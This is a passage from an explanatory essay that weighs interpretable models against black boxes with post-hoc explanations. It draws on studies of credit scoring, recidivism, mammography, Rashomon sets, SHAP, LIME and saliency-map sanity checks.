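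*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares this model with six others on ten test sets drawn from the FICO data.

| **Model** | **Accuracy** | **AUC** |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Support vector machine (curved boundary) | 72.7% | 0.799 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
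| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Support vector machine (straight boundary) | 72.0% | 0.795 |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |

Boosted trees are a long series of small trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. They have been the leading method for tabular data for years, and here a readable model did slightly better. But each model's accuracy varied by about two percentage points between test sets, so most of the ranking is unreliable, and it is safer to conclude that complexity brought no visible gain in accuracy.

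Rudin's warning about researchers who neglect to tune rival methods also applies to her own team's table, where the random forest's score is suspiciously low. However, *AI Explainability 360* (2021), from a competing team at IBM, provides some independent support. It puts the best accuracy of any model on these data at around 74%, almost exactly what the two-layer model achieved.

IBM's entry was even simpler, with two rules of three conditions each, and it was right 72% of the time. It won first place in a test where FICO showed data scientists the explanations and asked them to guess the model's output. The accuracy of their guesses counted for 70% of the score and their speed for 30%. The two rules would make about 20 more mistakes per 1,000 applicants than the best models. A lender might reasonably find that unacceptable, but it could still choose the two-layer model without losing any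 accuracy.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues found other readable models in between. A decision tree with seven leaves reached about 72% accuracy, and an additive model with 11 features reached 72.3% accuracy and an AUC of 0.790. Each took under ten seconds to compute.

They argue that FICO's applicants were unusually hard to predict, so interpretable models should do at least as well on easier problems. This doesn't follow, because if nobody can predict an outcome well, a complicated model has little room to improve on a simple one. On an easier problem, it may have more. Rudin's own theory of why simple models succeed also suggests this.

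### Why one of many good models may be simple

The statistician Leo Breiman coined the term Rashomon effect for the many good models that a dataset often has, after a 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

$$\hat{R}(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \}$$

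Here $\hat{L}(f)$ is the error of model *f* on the training data, $\hat{f}$ is the best model in the family, and θ is the margin. If the best model is wrong 28% of the time and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 29% of the time.

The first argument for expecting a simple model in that set is probabilistic. Suppose 1% of all the models in a large family are good, and 500 simple ones are scattered through the family at random. The chance that none of the 500 is good is about 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%, so at least one simple model is almost certainly good.

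Real Rashomon sets are far too small to hit by chance. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that even a large one makes up roughly 10⁻³⁷% of its model family, so five hundred models drawn at random from the family would almost certainly all miss it. Semenova and colleagues call the assumption of random scattering artificial, and they have a better argument.

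The argument starts by assuming that every complex model has a simple model close to it, meaning one that gives nearly the same outputs. A deep decision tree, for example, often has a shallow tree that approximates it. If similar models also have similar errors, a simple model close enough to a good complex one will be good too. We can picture the Rashomon set as a region with a complex model at every point. If the region is wide enough to hold a ball whose radius is the distance from its center to the nearest simple model, that ball contains a simple model. If the region holds four such balls that don't overlap, it contains at least four simple models.

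A simple model is only a rough copy of a complex one. A rough copy is still good enough in a large set, but in a very small set even a slight departure from the best model may raise the error too much.

The argument has a practical weakness because its guarantee depends on how models would perform on all future cases, which nobody can measure. Semenova and colleagues suggest checking instead whether several very different methods perform about equally well. If they do, the Rashomon set is probably large and a simple model is worth searching for. By this test, the FICO data were an excellent candidate for such a search.

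### From noisy outcomes to simple models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that some datasets have large Rashomon sets because of noise in their labels. A label is the outcome that a model tries to predict, and noise is the element of chance in it.

**Noise makes errors more variable.** If a model is wrong 10% of the time and noise flips a random quarter of the outcomes, the model will be wrong 30% of the time (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25). The variance of a yes-or-no error with probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), so it rises from 0.09 to 0.21.

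**More variable errors make training results less reliable.** Semenova and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse a good model can do on new cases than on its training data. The main term of that limit is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\log\frac{|R|}{\delta}}$$

where σ² is the largest variance among the good models, *n* is the number of training cases, |*R*| is the number of good models and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. If everything else stays the same, raising the variance from 0.09 to 0.21 makes this term about 50% larger.

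A flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training data, so it does well in training but badly on held-out cases. An analyst who sees this will switch to a simpler one. Semenova and colleagues simulated this choice on four real datasets and found that cross-validation picked shallower decision trees as they added noise.

A larger share of the models are good in a simpler family. Allowing deeper decision trees, for example, adds some good trees but many more bad ones. Across 19 datasets, the share of good models fell as the models became more complex. If a simple family still has many good models, one of them may be even simpler.

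Semenova and colleagues proved parts of this under specific assumptions, such as random flipping of labels, but they say that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. In one experiment, they flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets and found that the number of good decision trees of limited depth rose on average.

In the formula, *n* is in the denominator, so 100 times as many cases shrink the term to a tenth. A bank with millions of loans can fit a complicated model with much less risk of overfitting than a county with 7,000 defendants, even if their outcomes are equally noisy. Noise therefore favours simple models most strongly when data are limited.

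A drawback of having many good models is that they may make different predictions for the same person. Semenova and colleagues derive an upper limit on how often two good models disagree, on average. If the best model is wrong 28% of the time and the margin is one percentage point, the limit is 43% of people. If the best model is wrong only 5% of the time, the limit falls to 13%.

The models may also rely on different facts. On the FICO data, logistic regression relied heavily on the share of their available credit that people were using, while the two-layer model hardly relied on it. A rejected applicant who reads the bank's model learns the true reason for the decision. But another bank with an equally accurate model might have approved the loan, or rejected it for a different reason. Rudin regards having several accurate models to choose from as an advantage because experts can pick the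 one that makes the most sense to them, though the applicant may see the bank's choice as luck.

### Problems with little noise

Breiman thought that accuracy usually conflicted with simplicity, and called this the Occam dilemma. In her 2025 paper, Rudin argues that he was comparing complex models with simple ones that were too weak, namely linear models and the greedy trees produced by his own CART method. A computer from 1984 could hardly have found anything better. She thinks modern additive models and optimised trees remove the dilemma for most noisy tabular problems.

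Rudin does not extend this claim to problems without noise, such as spotting a chair in a photograph. She accepts that very complex neural networks dominate image recognition and language, and that the Rashomon effect may be weaker there.

Some tables also have little noise, and *Falling Trees*, by Babbar and colleagues, compares two kinds of readable model on such data. Both put the highest-risk groups near the top, but a falling tree may branch, while a falling rule list is a single sequence of rules. The percentages are average errors on test data.

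| **Dataset** | **Falling trees** | **Falling rule lists** |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 33.1% | 34.9% |
| NIJ Recidivism | 30.5% | 31.1% |
| FICO | 29.2% | 31.2% |
| Adult | 20.4% | 29.0% |
| Car Evaluation | 14.1% | 37.6% |
| Monks3 | 9.6% | 35.1% |
| Mushroom | 3.0% | 5.3% |

On the first three datasets, which are noisy, the stricter form lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. On Car Evaluation and Monks3, which Semenova and colleagues class among the cleaner datasets, it lowered accuracy by more than 20 points, because a single line of rules couldn't represent the real pattern in those data.

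But noise does not perfectly predict how much accuracy is lost. The Mushroom data are even cleaner, yet the rule lists lost only 2.3 points there, because a clean pattern can also be simple. Falling trees are also readable, so the large losses are a reason to avoid too narrow a form of model, not evidence that those problems need a black box.

### Newer black boxes

Most of the evidence for Rudin's claim uses boosted trees or ordinary neural networks as the standard. In 2025 and 2026 that standard rose.

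The new competitors are neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. The best known is TabPFN. A bank gives it a table of past loan applications with their outcomes, plus the new applications, and the network predicts the outcomes of the new ones in one pass without changing its parameters. Each prediction depends on both the pretrained parameters and the whole table of past cases, so it is even harder to follow than a prediction from boosted trees.

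*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared TabPFN with XGBoost, a popular version of boosted trees, on 49 datasets. TabPFN's average score was 0.854 and XGBoost's was 0.828. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.010 to 0.047, so TabPFN's lead is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of datasets.

Credit is a more direct test because it is one of Rudin's main examples. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compares 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. The newest pretrained networks, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results. Their lead was largest when there were few past cases or defaults were rare.

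This is hard to reconcile with Rudin's 2025 paper, which says that complex neural networks haven't made noticeable progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". Predicting loan default is a noisy problem, and two complex networks ranked first.

It also exposes an assumption in the four-step argument, that an analyst fits the model to the small, noisy dataset. Noise makes a complex model fitted this way less accurate. The pretrained networks use patterns learned from other tables instead of being fitted to the bank's few loans, so they can be very complex without overfitting them. A simple model that is just as accurate may still exist, but with so few loans an analyst might be unable to distinguish it from simple models that are accurate only on the training data.

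None of this shows that readable models are now far behind. TabPFN beat XGBoost, but both are black boxes, and on the FICO data readable models had matched or beaten boosted trees. Baesens and colleagues themselves cite several studies in which interpretable methods for credit lost little or no accuracy. However, a readable model that matches boosted trees may no longer match the best available model. Anyone defending a points table in 2026 should also test it against a pretrained network.

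In *xRFM*, Beaglehole and Belkin (2025) present their method as both accurate and interpretable. They compared it with 31 others, including boosted trees and an earlier TabPFN. It did best across 100 datasets that involved predicting a number, and it beat boosted trees across 200 that involved predicting a category. They call it interpretable because it produces a matrix showing which features, and which combinations of features, its predictions are most sensitive to. That matrix is useful to a developer, but the method predicts by combining a tree with kernel machines, which compare a new case with many past ones. A loan applicant could not work through that calculation by hand the way they could with a points table.

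### Mammograms

Predicting disease from medical images is difficult for two reasons. Whether a woman will develop breast cancer within five years is partly a matter of chance, as re-arrest is. The input is also a grid of pixels, and no single pixel means anything on its own.

Mirai is a black box model that predicts breast cancer risk from mammograms. Rudin's team found that it relies on differences between the left and right breasts. Doctors can also use the Tyrer-Cuzick model, which relies on conventional risk factors. According to *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening*, a large study by Arasu and colleagues found a five-year AUC of 0.67 for Mirai and 0.61 for Tyrer-Cuzick. In 100 pairs of women, each with one who developed cancer and one who didn't, Mirai would correctly rank the woman who developed cancer as higher risk in about six more pairs than Tyrer-Cuzick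 would.

It would be easy to read this as the price of interpretability, but an earlier study by Yala and colleagues suggests otherwise. *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis* gives the AUCs of their four models:

| **Model** | **AUC** |
|---|---|
| Tyrer-Cuzick | 0.62 |
| Logistic regression on clinical risk factors | 0.67 |
| Deep learning on mammograms | 0.68 |
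| Deep learning on mammograms and risk factors | 0.70 |

A plain logistic regression closed most of the gap between Tyrer-Cuzick and deep learning. Much of deep learning's apparent advantage therefore came from comparing it with an old model. Combining the risk factors with the images gave the best result, which suggests that mammograms contain some information that the risk factors don't.

AUCs also vary too much between studies to be a fair way of comparing models tested in different ones. *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Imaging Biomarker Based on Mammography for Breast Cancer Risk Prediction* reports a five-year AUC of 0.81 for a new image model, which performed about as well as Mirai, and 0.57 for Tyrer-Cuzick. Nearly a quarter of the mammograms in that test were taken before a cancer diagnosis, a far larger share than in ordinary screening.

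The fairest comparison gives both models the same images. Rudin's team did this when it compared Mirai with the team's simpler model, AsymMirai, which came close to matching it. For photographs, Rudin says that the networks her group designed to compare parts of pictures are about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. So image models can be made somewhat interpretable with little loss of accuracy. But in cancer screening, even a small loss can mean missed cases. A hospital that uses Mirai to avoid that gets a model that *Are better AI algorithms for breast cancer detection also better at predicting risk?* describes as largely a black box, with no clear reason for its good performance.

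### Effort instead of accuracy

Rudin sees extra work as the real drawback of an interpretable model. Part of that work comes from what Rudin, Zhong and colleagues call the interaction bottleneck. An expert finds a fault in a readable model and asks for a change. The analyst then has to express the objection mathematically, run the search again and bring back a new model, which may have a different fault.

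Their solution is to compute the whole Rashomon set once and let the expert browse it. For the COMPAS data, an algorithm called TreeFARMS listed the 1,365 best small trees, which people could explore in an interactive display. Someone who objects to a tree that uses a certain feature can look for an equally good one without it.

Listing every good tree takes a huge amount of computation, because 20 yes-or-no features allow about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees of depth four. Heile and colleagues' algorithm, PRAXIS, gives up the guarantee of finding every good tree, but in their tests it regularly found almost all of them, using far less time and memory than earlier methods.

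The expert is harder to replace. FICO had done much of the expert's work for the entrants by supplying 23 meaningful features. A hospital starting with handwritten notes and raw test results would have to do that work before building a model.

Black boxes have become easier to use. Baesens and colleagues ran the pretrained networks without tuning them for the task. A small lender could get an accurate prediction from one in an afternoon, while it might need weeks with a credit expert to get a readable model it trusts. But the expert may also find faults in the data, as the engineers in New York did, and a benchmark on a fixed dataset can't measure that benefit.

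### Where the premise holds

The evidence for Rudin's accuracy premise is strongest for tabular data with meaningful columns, when the outcome depends heavily on chance. The clearest case is re-arrest, which a few rules predicted as well as COMPAS and a random forest did. A court that used those rules would lose almost no accuracy.

The evidence that an interpretable model costs no accuracy is almost as strong for credit scoring, but less certain than it looked in 2018. On FICO's data, an interpretable model was as accurate as any other. For a lender with few past loans or very few defaults, a pretrained network may now be noticeably more accurate, and only a test on the lender's own records can show by how much.

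For tabular data with little noise, an interpretable model's accuracy depends on finding the right form, and a very short model can be badly wrong. For images, the premise that interpretability need not reduce accuracy holds only in a weaker form: people can understand part of what a model does, and accuracy falls slightly. For text, nobody has yet settled what an interpretable language model would be.

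An organisation that doesn't know which kind of problem it has can find out with little effort by running a logistic regression, boosted trees and a pretrained network on the same records. If all three perform about equally well, a simple model that matches them probably exists and is worth looking for. If the most complex one is clearly more accurate, the organisation at least knows how much accuracy a readable model would have to recover.

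## Can explanations of a black box be trusted?

An organisation that finds a black box more accurate can keep it and add a post-hoc explanation. Rudin objects that such explanations are unfaithful to the black box or leave out too much. The strength of her objection depends partly on the explanation method, because methods that look alike can be used to answer different questions.

### How the common methods work

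Suppose a bank's model approves or refuses applicants based on two facts, whether they recently missed a payment and whether they have high debt. One version refuses only people with both problems, while another refuses anyone with at least one. An applicant with both is refused either way, and wants to know whether paying off the debt would have helped. It would have under the first version, but not the second.

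Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a prize among the members of a team. To apply them to a prediction, software starts from a baseline, here an applicant with neither problem. It then switches the features to the real applicant's values one at a time and records how much each switch changes the output. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

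$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{d!}\sum_{r}\big[v(B_r\cup\{i\})-v(B_r)\big]$$

Here *d* is the number of features, and *r* runs through all *d*! possible orders. *B*ᵣ is the set of features that come before feature *i* in order *r*, and *v* is the output after the software has switched the features in a given set. With two features, A comes first in one order and second in the other.

| | **"A and B"** | **"A or B"** |
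|---|---|---|
| **Output with neither** | 0 | 0 |
| **Output with one of them** | 0 | 1 |
| **Output with both** | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of A** | ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.5 | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5 |
| **Shapley value of B** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Output after removing one from both** | 0 | 1 |

Both models therefore give the applicant the same explanation, 0.5 for the missed payment and 0.5 for the debt. The numbers are correct as defined. They show the applicant that the two facts mattered equally, but not whether either one alone would have been enough for the bank to refuse the loan.

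A cruder method called occlusion removes one feature and measures how far the output falls. For the applicant with both problems, it scores each problem 1 under the "and" model and 0 under the "or" model, which is enough to answer the question about the debt. But someone who saw the two zeros might conclude that neither problem mattered.

SHAP, a popular method for calculating Shapley values, usually replaces the single baseline with an average over other people in the data. The 23 features in the FICO credit data have 8.4 million possible subsets, so software needs sampling or shortcuts to estimate the values.

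LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model around one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a way to explain a prediction by any model. It has five steps:

1. Describe the case by parts that a person can recognise, such as the words in an email or patches of a photograph.
2. Make thousands of copies, each with some of the parts removed at random.
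3. Run the black box on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance *D* from the original, $\pi = e^{-D^2/\sigma^2}$.
5. Choose a linear model *g* that uses only a few parts, ten for example, and comes as close as possible to the black box *f* by making $\sum \pi\,(f-g)^2$ small.

The coefficients of *g* are the explanation. Suppose LIME tries the four combinations of the applicant's two problems, with a weight of 1 for the real record, 1/3 for each copy with one problem removed and 1/9 for the copy with both removed. This time the explanations differ, with coefficients of 0.75 each for the "and" model and 0.25 each for the "or" model. But if the designer sets σ very high, which an applicant would probably never hear about, the four weights become almost equal and both models get coefficients of about 0.5 each again.

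Because the copies are random, LIME's explanation can also change from one run to the next. Ribeiro and colleagues thought LIME was fairly robust to this because it gives distant copies little weight, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook.

A basic saliency map most strongly colours the pixels with the largest gradients, meaning those where a very slight change would most affect the output. For a linear model such as *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the gradient is (*w*₁, *w*₂), which fully describes how the output responds to the inputs. For a neural network, the gradient describes this only for images almost identical to the one being explained. A variant called integrated gradients averages the gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image.

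Even an accurate map shows only where the important pixels are. *Signal or noise?*, which tests these methods on heart recordings, gives the example of a map that highlights the T-wave, a bump near the end of each heartbeat. A cardiologist can't tell from the map whether the network used the bump's height, shape or timing.

Rudin's nearly identical maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" have the same gap. She also complains that researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label. Saliency maps tend to highlight edges, so the maps for every label could look alike even if the network were always wrong. A reader who sees only the husky map would trust both the map and the network.

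### Would a perfect explanation replace the model?

Rudin argues that a perfect explanation would make the black box redundant, and she is right about explanations of a whole model. If a short list of rules gave the same answer as a neural network for every possible applicant, the bank could use the list instead of the network. If the only perfect copy were as complicated as the network, it wouldn't explain anything. Ribeiro and colleagues made much the same point when they introduced LIME. They wrote that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model, so they settled for faithfulness near a single case.

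An explanation can also match every output and still be unfaithful to the model. Rudin describes a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race in her data. An explanation based on race could approximate the model's predictions fairly well, although the model never uses race. She suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends". A judge who read "summary" instead of "explanation" would have less reason to think the model used race.

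The redundancy argument fails for narrower explanations. Suppose the bank's network approves everyone who has low debt and no missed payments in five years. That rule is completely faithful for those people, but the bank still needs the network for everyone else. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) call such a rule a perfect anchor and prove that it adds information beyond the prediction, even if the model is an arbitrarily large decision tree.

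The bank can't easily know that a rule has no exceptions. If it checks 1,000 random applicants who fit the rule and finds no exceptions, the true rate of exceptions could still be about 0.3%. It is easier to find out whether the model would have approved one applicant without the debt, because the bank can remove the debt from that person's record and run the model again. The answer is exactly right, and the bank still needs the model for other applicants.

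Rudin's remaining objection is that narrow explanations leave out too much. They often do, but an incomplete explanation need not be wrong. It can fully answer an applicant who asked only about the debt, though not a regulator who wants to know how the bank treats everyone.

Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. A bank can catch some of the explanation's errors by comparing its prediction with the black box's decision. If the explanation predicts an approval but the black box refused the loan, the explanation is wrong for that applicant, and the bank shouldn't use it. Even when the two agree, the explanation may give the wrong reason for the decision.

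The rate of agreement alone doesn't show how well a rule explains a black box, because it also matters which cases the rule gets wrong. Suppose a bank's black box refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants. The rule "approve everyone" agrees with it in 90% of cases but explains none of the refusals. Another rule might refuse the same 100 people plus 100 more whom the bank only just approved. It also agrees in 90% of cases, but it could give a refused applicant a fair idea of what went wrong.

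Rudin also concludes that if people can't trust the explanations, they can't trust the black box either. That doesn't follow, because a poor description of a model is not evidence that its predictions are poor, and the bank can measure the accuracy of the predictions separately. But an explanation that can't be trusted gives nobody an additional reason to trust the model.

### Catching a bad model

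Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

On a new collection of web pages about religion, that classifier was right only 57.3% of the time. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many of the misleading words, scored lower on the original test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the worse classifier. Most of the people recruited online to compare LIME explanations of the two chose the second, though they were not experts in machine learning.

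In another experiment, the team deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it had labelled a wolf. Ten of the students trusted the classifier. After all the students saw LIME highlight the snow, only three did. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cause rose from 12 to 25.

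The fault in this experiment was very large, and the students had all taken a course in machine learning. An explanation can also point to a fault that the model does not have. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, trained networks to classify shapes and then added a bright pixel to the corner of some test images. The pixel matched the correct label, but the networks could not have learned that. Several explanation methods nevertheless shifted importance to the pixel.

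Tan and colleagues count this as an error in the explanations because they assume that the pixel doesn't affect the network. That assumption may not always hold, because a network can respond to a bright pixel even if none appeared in its training data. In that case, highlighting the pixel would be correct. A developer could test this by removing the pixel and checking whether the output changes.

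### Do saliency maps depend on the model?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so a map that hardly changes can't reflect what the trained network learned. In a second test, they compared maps from a normal network with maps from one trained on the same images with shuffled labels.

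Two methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that they had done very well on other measures of quality, even though their maps didn't depend on the network's parameters or its training data. People had judged the maps partly by whether they looked sensible, and a map that cleanly outlines a dog looks sensible even if it doesn't reflect what the network is doing.

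*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depended on the images and did not apply to those methods in general. The researchers made pictures that contained several objects and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. The maps highlighted the right object for each network and differed from those of a network with random parameters. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient method both passed. The choice of images probably mattered partly because an ordinary photograph of one animal contains little else for a map to highlight.

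Neither version of the test would detect the problem with the husky and the flute, because a map can depend on the network's parameters and still give a person no idea what the network did with the pixels.

### What feature scores can't guarantee

SHAP and integrated gradients give each feature a score, called its attribution. Both methods are complete, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for a given case and its average output over the baseline. Many people take completeness as a reason to rely on these methods. Both are also linear, which means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each attribution depends only on that feature's own function.

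Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that these properties don't help answer the common question of what would happen if a feature changed. Suppose a model's only feature is how many credit cards a person has, and the credit score it predicts averages 0.50 and is highest for people with three cards. Someone with four cards scores 0.70, so completeness requires the attribution to be 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20. A fifth card would lower the score, even though the positive attribution seems to suggest that more cards are better.

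Another model might have the same average and give the applicant the same 0.70, but reward every extra card, and its attribution would also be +0.20. In general, Bilodeau and colleagues can construct a model that combines any behaviour near the applicant with any attribution. They do this by changing how the model treats people very different from the applicant, which changes the average.

A person who ignored the model and guessed "more cards would help" 80% of the time would be right in 80% of the cases where that is true and in 20% of the cases where it is false. The theorem shows that no way of reading complete and linear attributions can guarantee a better combination of these two rates if the model could be any member of a fairly rich class, such as neural networks. The attributions work properly for linear models.

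Attributions might still usually work on real networks despite the theorem, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each dataset, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and compared the real effect with the effect inferred from the attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tables. Every method was close to guessing on images, though they tested single pixels, and people rarely want to know what one pixel does.

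One team studying clinical trials drew this kind of conclusion when it took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. That doesn't follow from the values alone. In the credit card example, anyone whose score equaled the average would get an attribution of zero, even if one more card would change the score a lot.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to ask and then running the model repeatedly while changing the feature in question. This post-hoc method works on a black box, so their result counts against the popular general-purpose scores but not against every attempt to explain an opaque model.

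Günther and colleagues reach a broader result for tables of data. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions for other people that the prediction alone left open. For sufficiently complex models, gradients and SHAP values are never informative in this sense. A decision tree with no limit on its size can treat any one person as a special case, so knowing the SHAP values for one applicant, or even a thousand, doesn't help determine how it treats anyone else in a sample.

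The same methods become informative once people know a limit on the model's complexity, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. Günther and colleagues present this as support for the conjecture, close to Rudin's view, that a model can have useful local explanations everywhere only if it is already simple. A model can be simple in their sense and still be too large for anyone to follow. A tree of depth 20, for example, can have more than a million end points, yet an explanation can still add information about it. A company that wanted people to rely on its explanations could publish such a limit alongside them.

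Günther and colleagues also use "uninformative" in a strict sense. For trees of unlimited size, they class a rule as uninformative even if it correctly describes 90% of the people it covers, because any particular person might be an exception. Someone picked at random from that group would still have a 90% chance of getting the predicted decision. Günther and colleagues leave this kind of reasoning to future work, and they accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for debugging. An applicant challenging a refusal needs more certainty than a developer looking for possible faults.

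All these results hold even if the bank is honest. Günther and colleagues point out that a model's owner can also make explanations misleading, and that outsiders find this hard to detect.

### Problems that readable models share

Some common complaints about explanations also apply to interpretable models. In *Signal or noise?*, researchers trained networks on the same heart recordings from different random starting points. The networks were all accurate, but the average correlation between their saliency maps was only 0.52. The maps may have been unfaithful, or the networks may have learned to rely on different parts of the heartbeat, in which case faithful maps should differ.

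*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that this conflict is unavoidable when features are strongly correlated. Suppose income and years in work rise together, and training can produce either a model that relies mainly on income or an equally accurate one that relies mainly on years in work. A faithful ranking must put a different feature first for each model, but a stable ranking must put the same feature first for both. A complete ranking can't leave the two unranked, so no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

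Because of the Rashomon effect, models that rely on different features can be about equally accurate. This is true of readable models too, so a scientist who wants to know which feature matters in the world can't settle the question with either kind. An applicant refused a loan only needs to know which feature the bank's model used. A points table shows that, while with a black box the applicant has to hope the explanation is faithful.

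Critics also complain that explanations give importance to features that have nothing to do with the outcome. Suppose a faulty monitor records a patient's blood pressure plus some electrical noise, and a second sensor records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first. The second reading is unrelated to any disease, but *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients among the methods that would give it importance.

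That correctly describes the model, which does use the second sensor. It misleads only people who assume an important feature is a sign of disease. A doctor reading a plain linear model would see a coefficient of −1 for the same sensor and could make the same mistake.

### Rebuilding predictions from explanations

If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, people should be able to predict the model's output from it. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turned this into a test. For each feature, they drew a curve showing how its value raises or lowers the output. To predict a new case, they read one number off each curve and added the numbers up. They fitted nothing except the overall level, so a good score had to come from the explanation.

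Two of the four methods Selbæk and Hammer tested, partial dependence and accumulated local effects (ALE), produce curves. Partial dependence sets a feature to one value for everyone in the data, averages the model's outputs and repeats this for other values. ALE adds up the changes in output over many small steps in the feature, using only people whose values are close to each step. The other two methods, SHAP and LIME, give separate numbers for each person, so Selbæk and Hammer grouped people with similar feature values and averaged their numbers to make a curve.

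They used 13 real datasets, 9 synthetic ones and four kinds of black box: random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. They measured R² against the black box's own outputs on new cases, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. For the eight real datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, they could also calculate the AUC for the real outcomes.

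| **Predictor** | **R² against the black box** | **AUC for real outcomes** |
|---|---|---|
| Black boxes (average of four) | – | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the outcomes | – | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.80 | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.70 | 0.890 |
| Linear model fitted to the outcomes | – | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from ALE | 0.71 | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.54 | 0.845 |

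The explanations carried real information. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each SHAP curve, R² fell from 0.80 to −0.42, which is much worse than predicting the average.

The ranking of the methods depended on whether the features were related to each other. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent, adding up partial dependence curves gives the best additive summary of the black box. SHAP was slightly worse than partial dependence on the synthetic data with independent features, but it did better on 12 of the 13 real datasets, where features are related.

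Selbæk and Hammer say that their results don't settle the dispute with Rudin but "lean the other way". Choosing the additive model, which they treat as the interpretable alternative, meant giving up some of the black boxes' accuracy. The predictor rebuilt from SHAP scored within 0.005 of the additive model, so the explanation would give readers nearly as much information about the outcome as the interpretable model. An organisation could then use the more accurate black box and lose little of the insight. They add that a score like this doesn't measure whether people can audit or contest a decision.

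The first part of this is fair evidence that readability reduces accuracy, but only slightly. Given 100 pairs of cases, each with one positive and one negative, the black boxes would rank about two more pairs correctly than the additive model. Selbæk and Hammer also tried only one kind of flexible, readable model. An additive model that allowed a few combinations of features, or an optimised tree, might have closed some of the gap. On the other hand, one of the datasets has 57 features. A model with 57 curves is not easy to read, and one with fewer curves might have been less accurate.

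The second part is weaker, because predicting the outcome is not the same as describing the black box. Even the SHAP curves missed about a fifth of the variation in the black box's outputs. Selbæk and Hammer estimate that related features usually lower R² by 1% to 2%, based on synthetic data with mild correlations. On their real data, rescaling the partial dependence curves to fit the black box raised R² from 0.70 to 0.81, so the unscaled curves had lost far more than 2%. They also left out one real dataset because partial dependence failed so badly on it for one black box that the result dominated the averages. They acknowledge that this removed evidence of the failure their theory predicts.

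They also found problems with the usual ways of grading explanations. They added noise to explanations or shuffled them, then checked whether six measures of quality rated the original better than the damaged version. Their own measure did so 97% of the time, and an established one called faithfulness correlation did so 98% of the time. Two others, complexity and sparseness, rated the damaged version better about two-thirds of the time. Those two give good scores to explanations that concentrate on a few features, whether or not they are the right ones, so a vendor could report an excellent score on either for an explanation that is mostly noise.

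The explanation software needs checking too. In one mode, the standard LIME program stores its coefficients under one label and a copy with the signs reversed under another. Anyone who reads the more obvious label gets the reversed copy, so in every explanation a feature that raised the prediction seems to have lowered it. Selbæk and Hammer noticed this while writing their code. It illustrates Rudin's complaint that a black box with an explanation gives people two things to troubleshoot.

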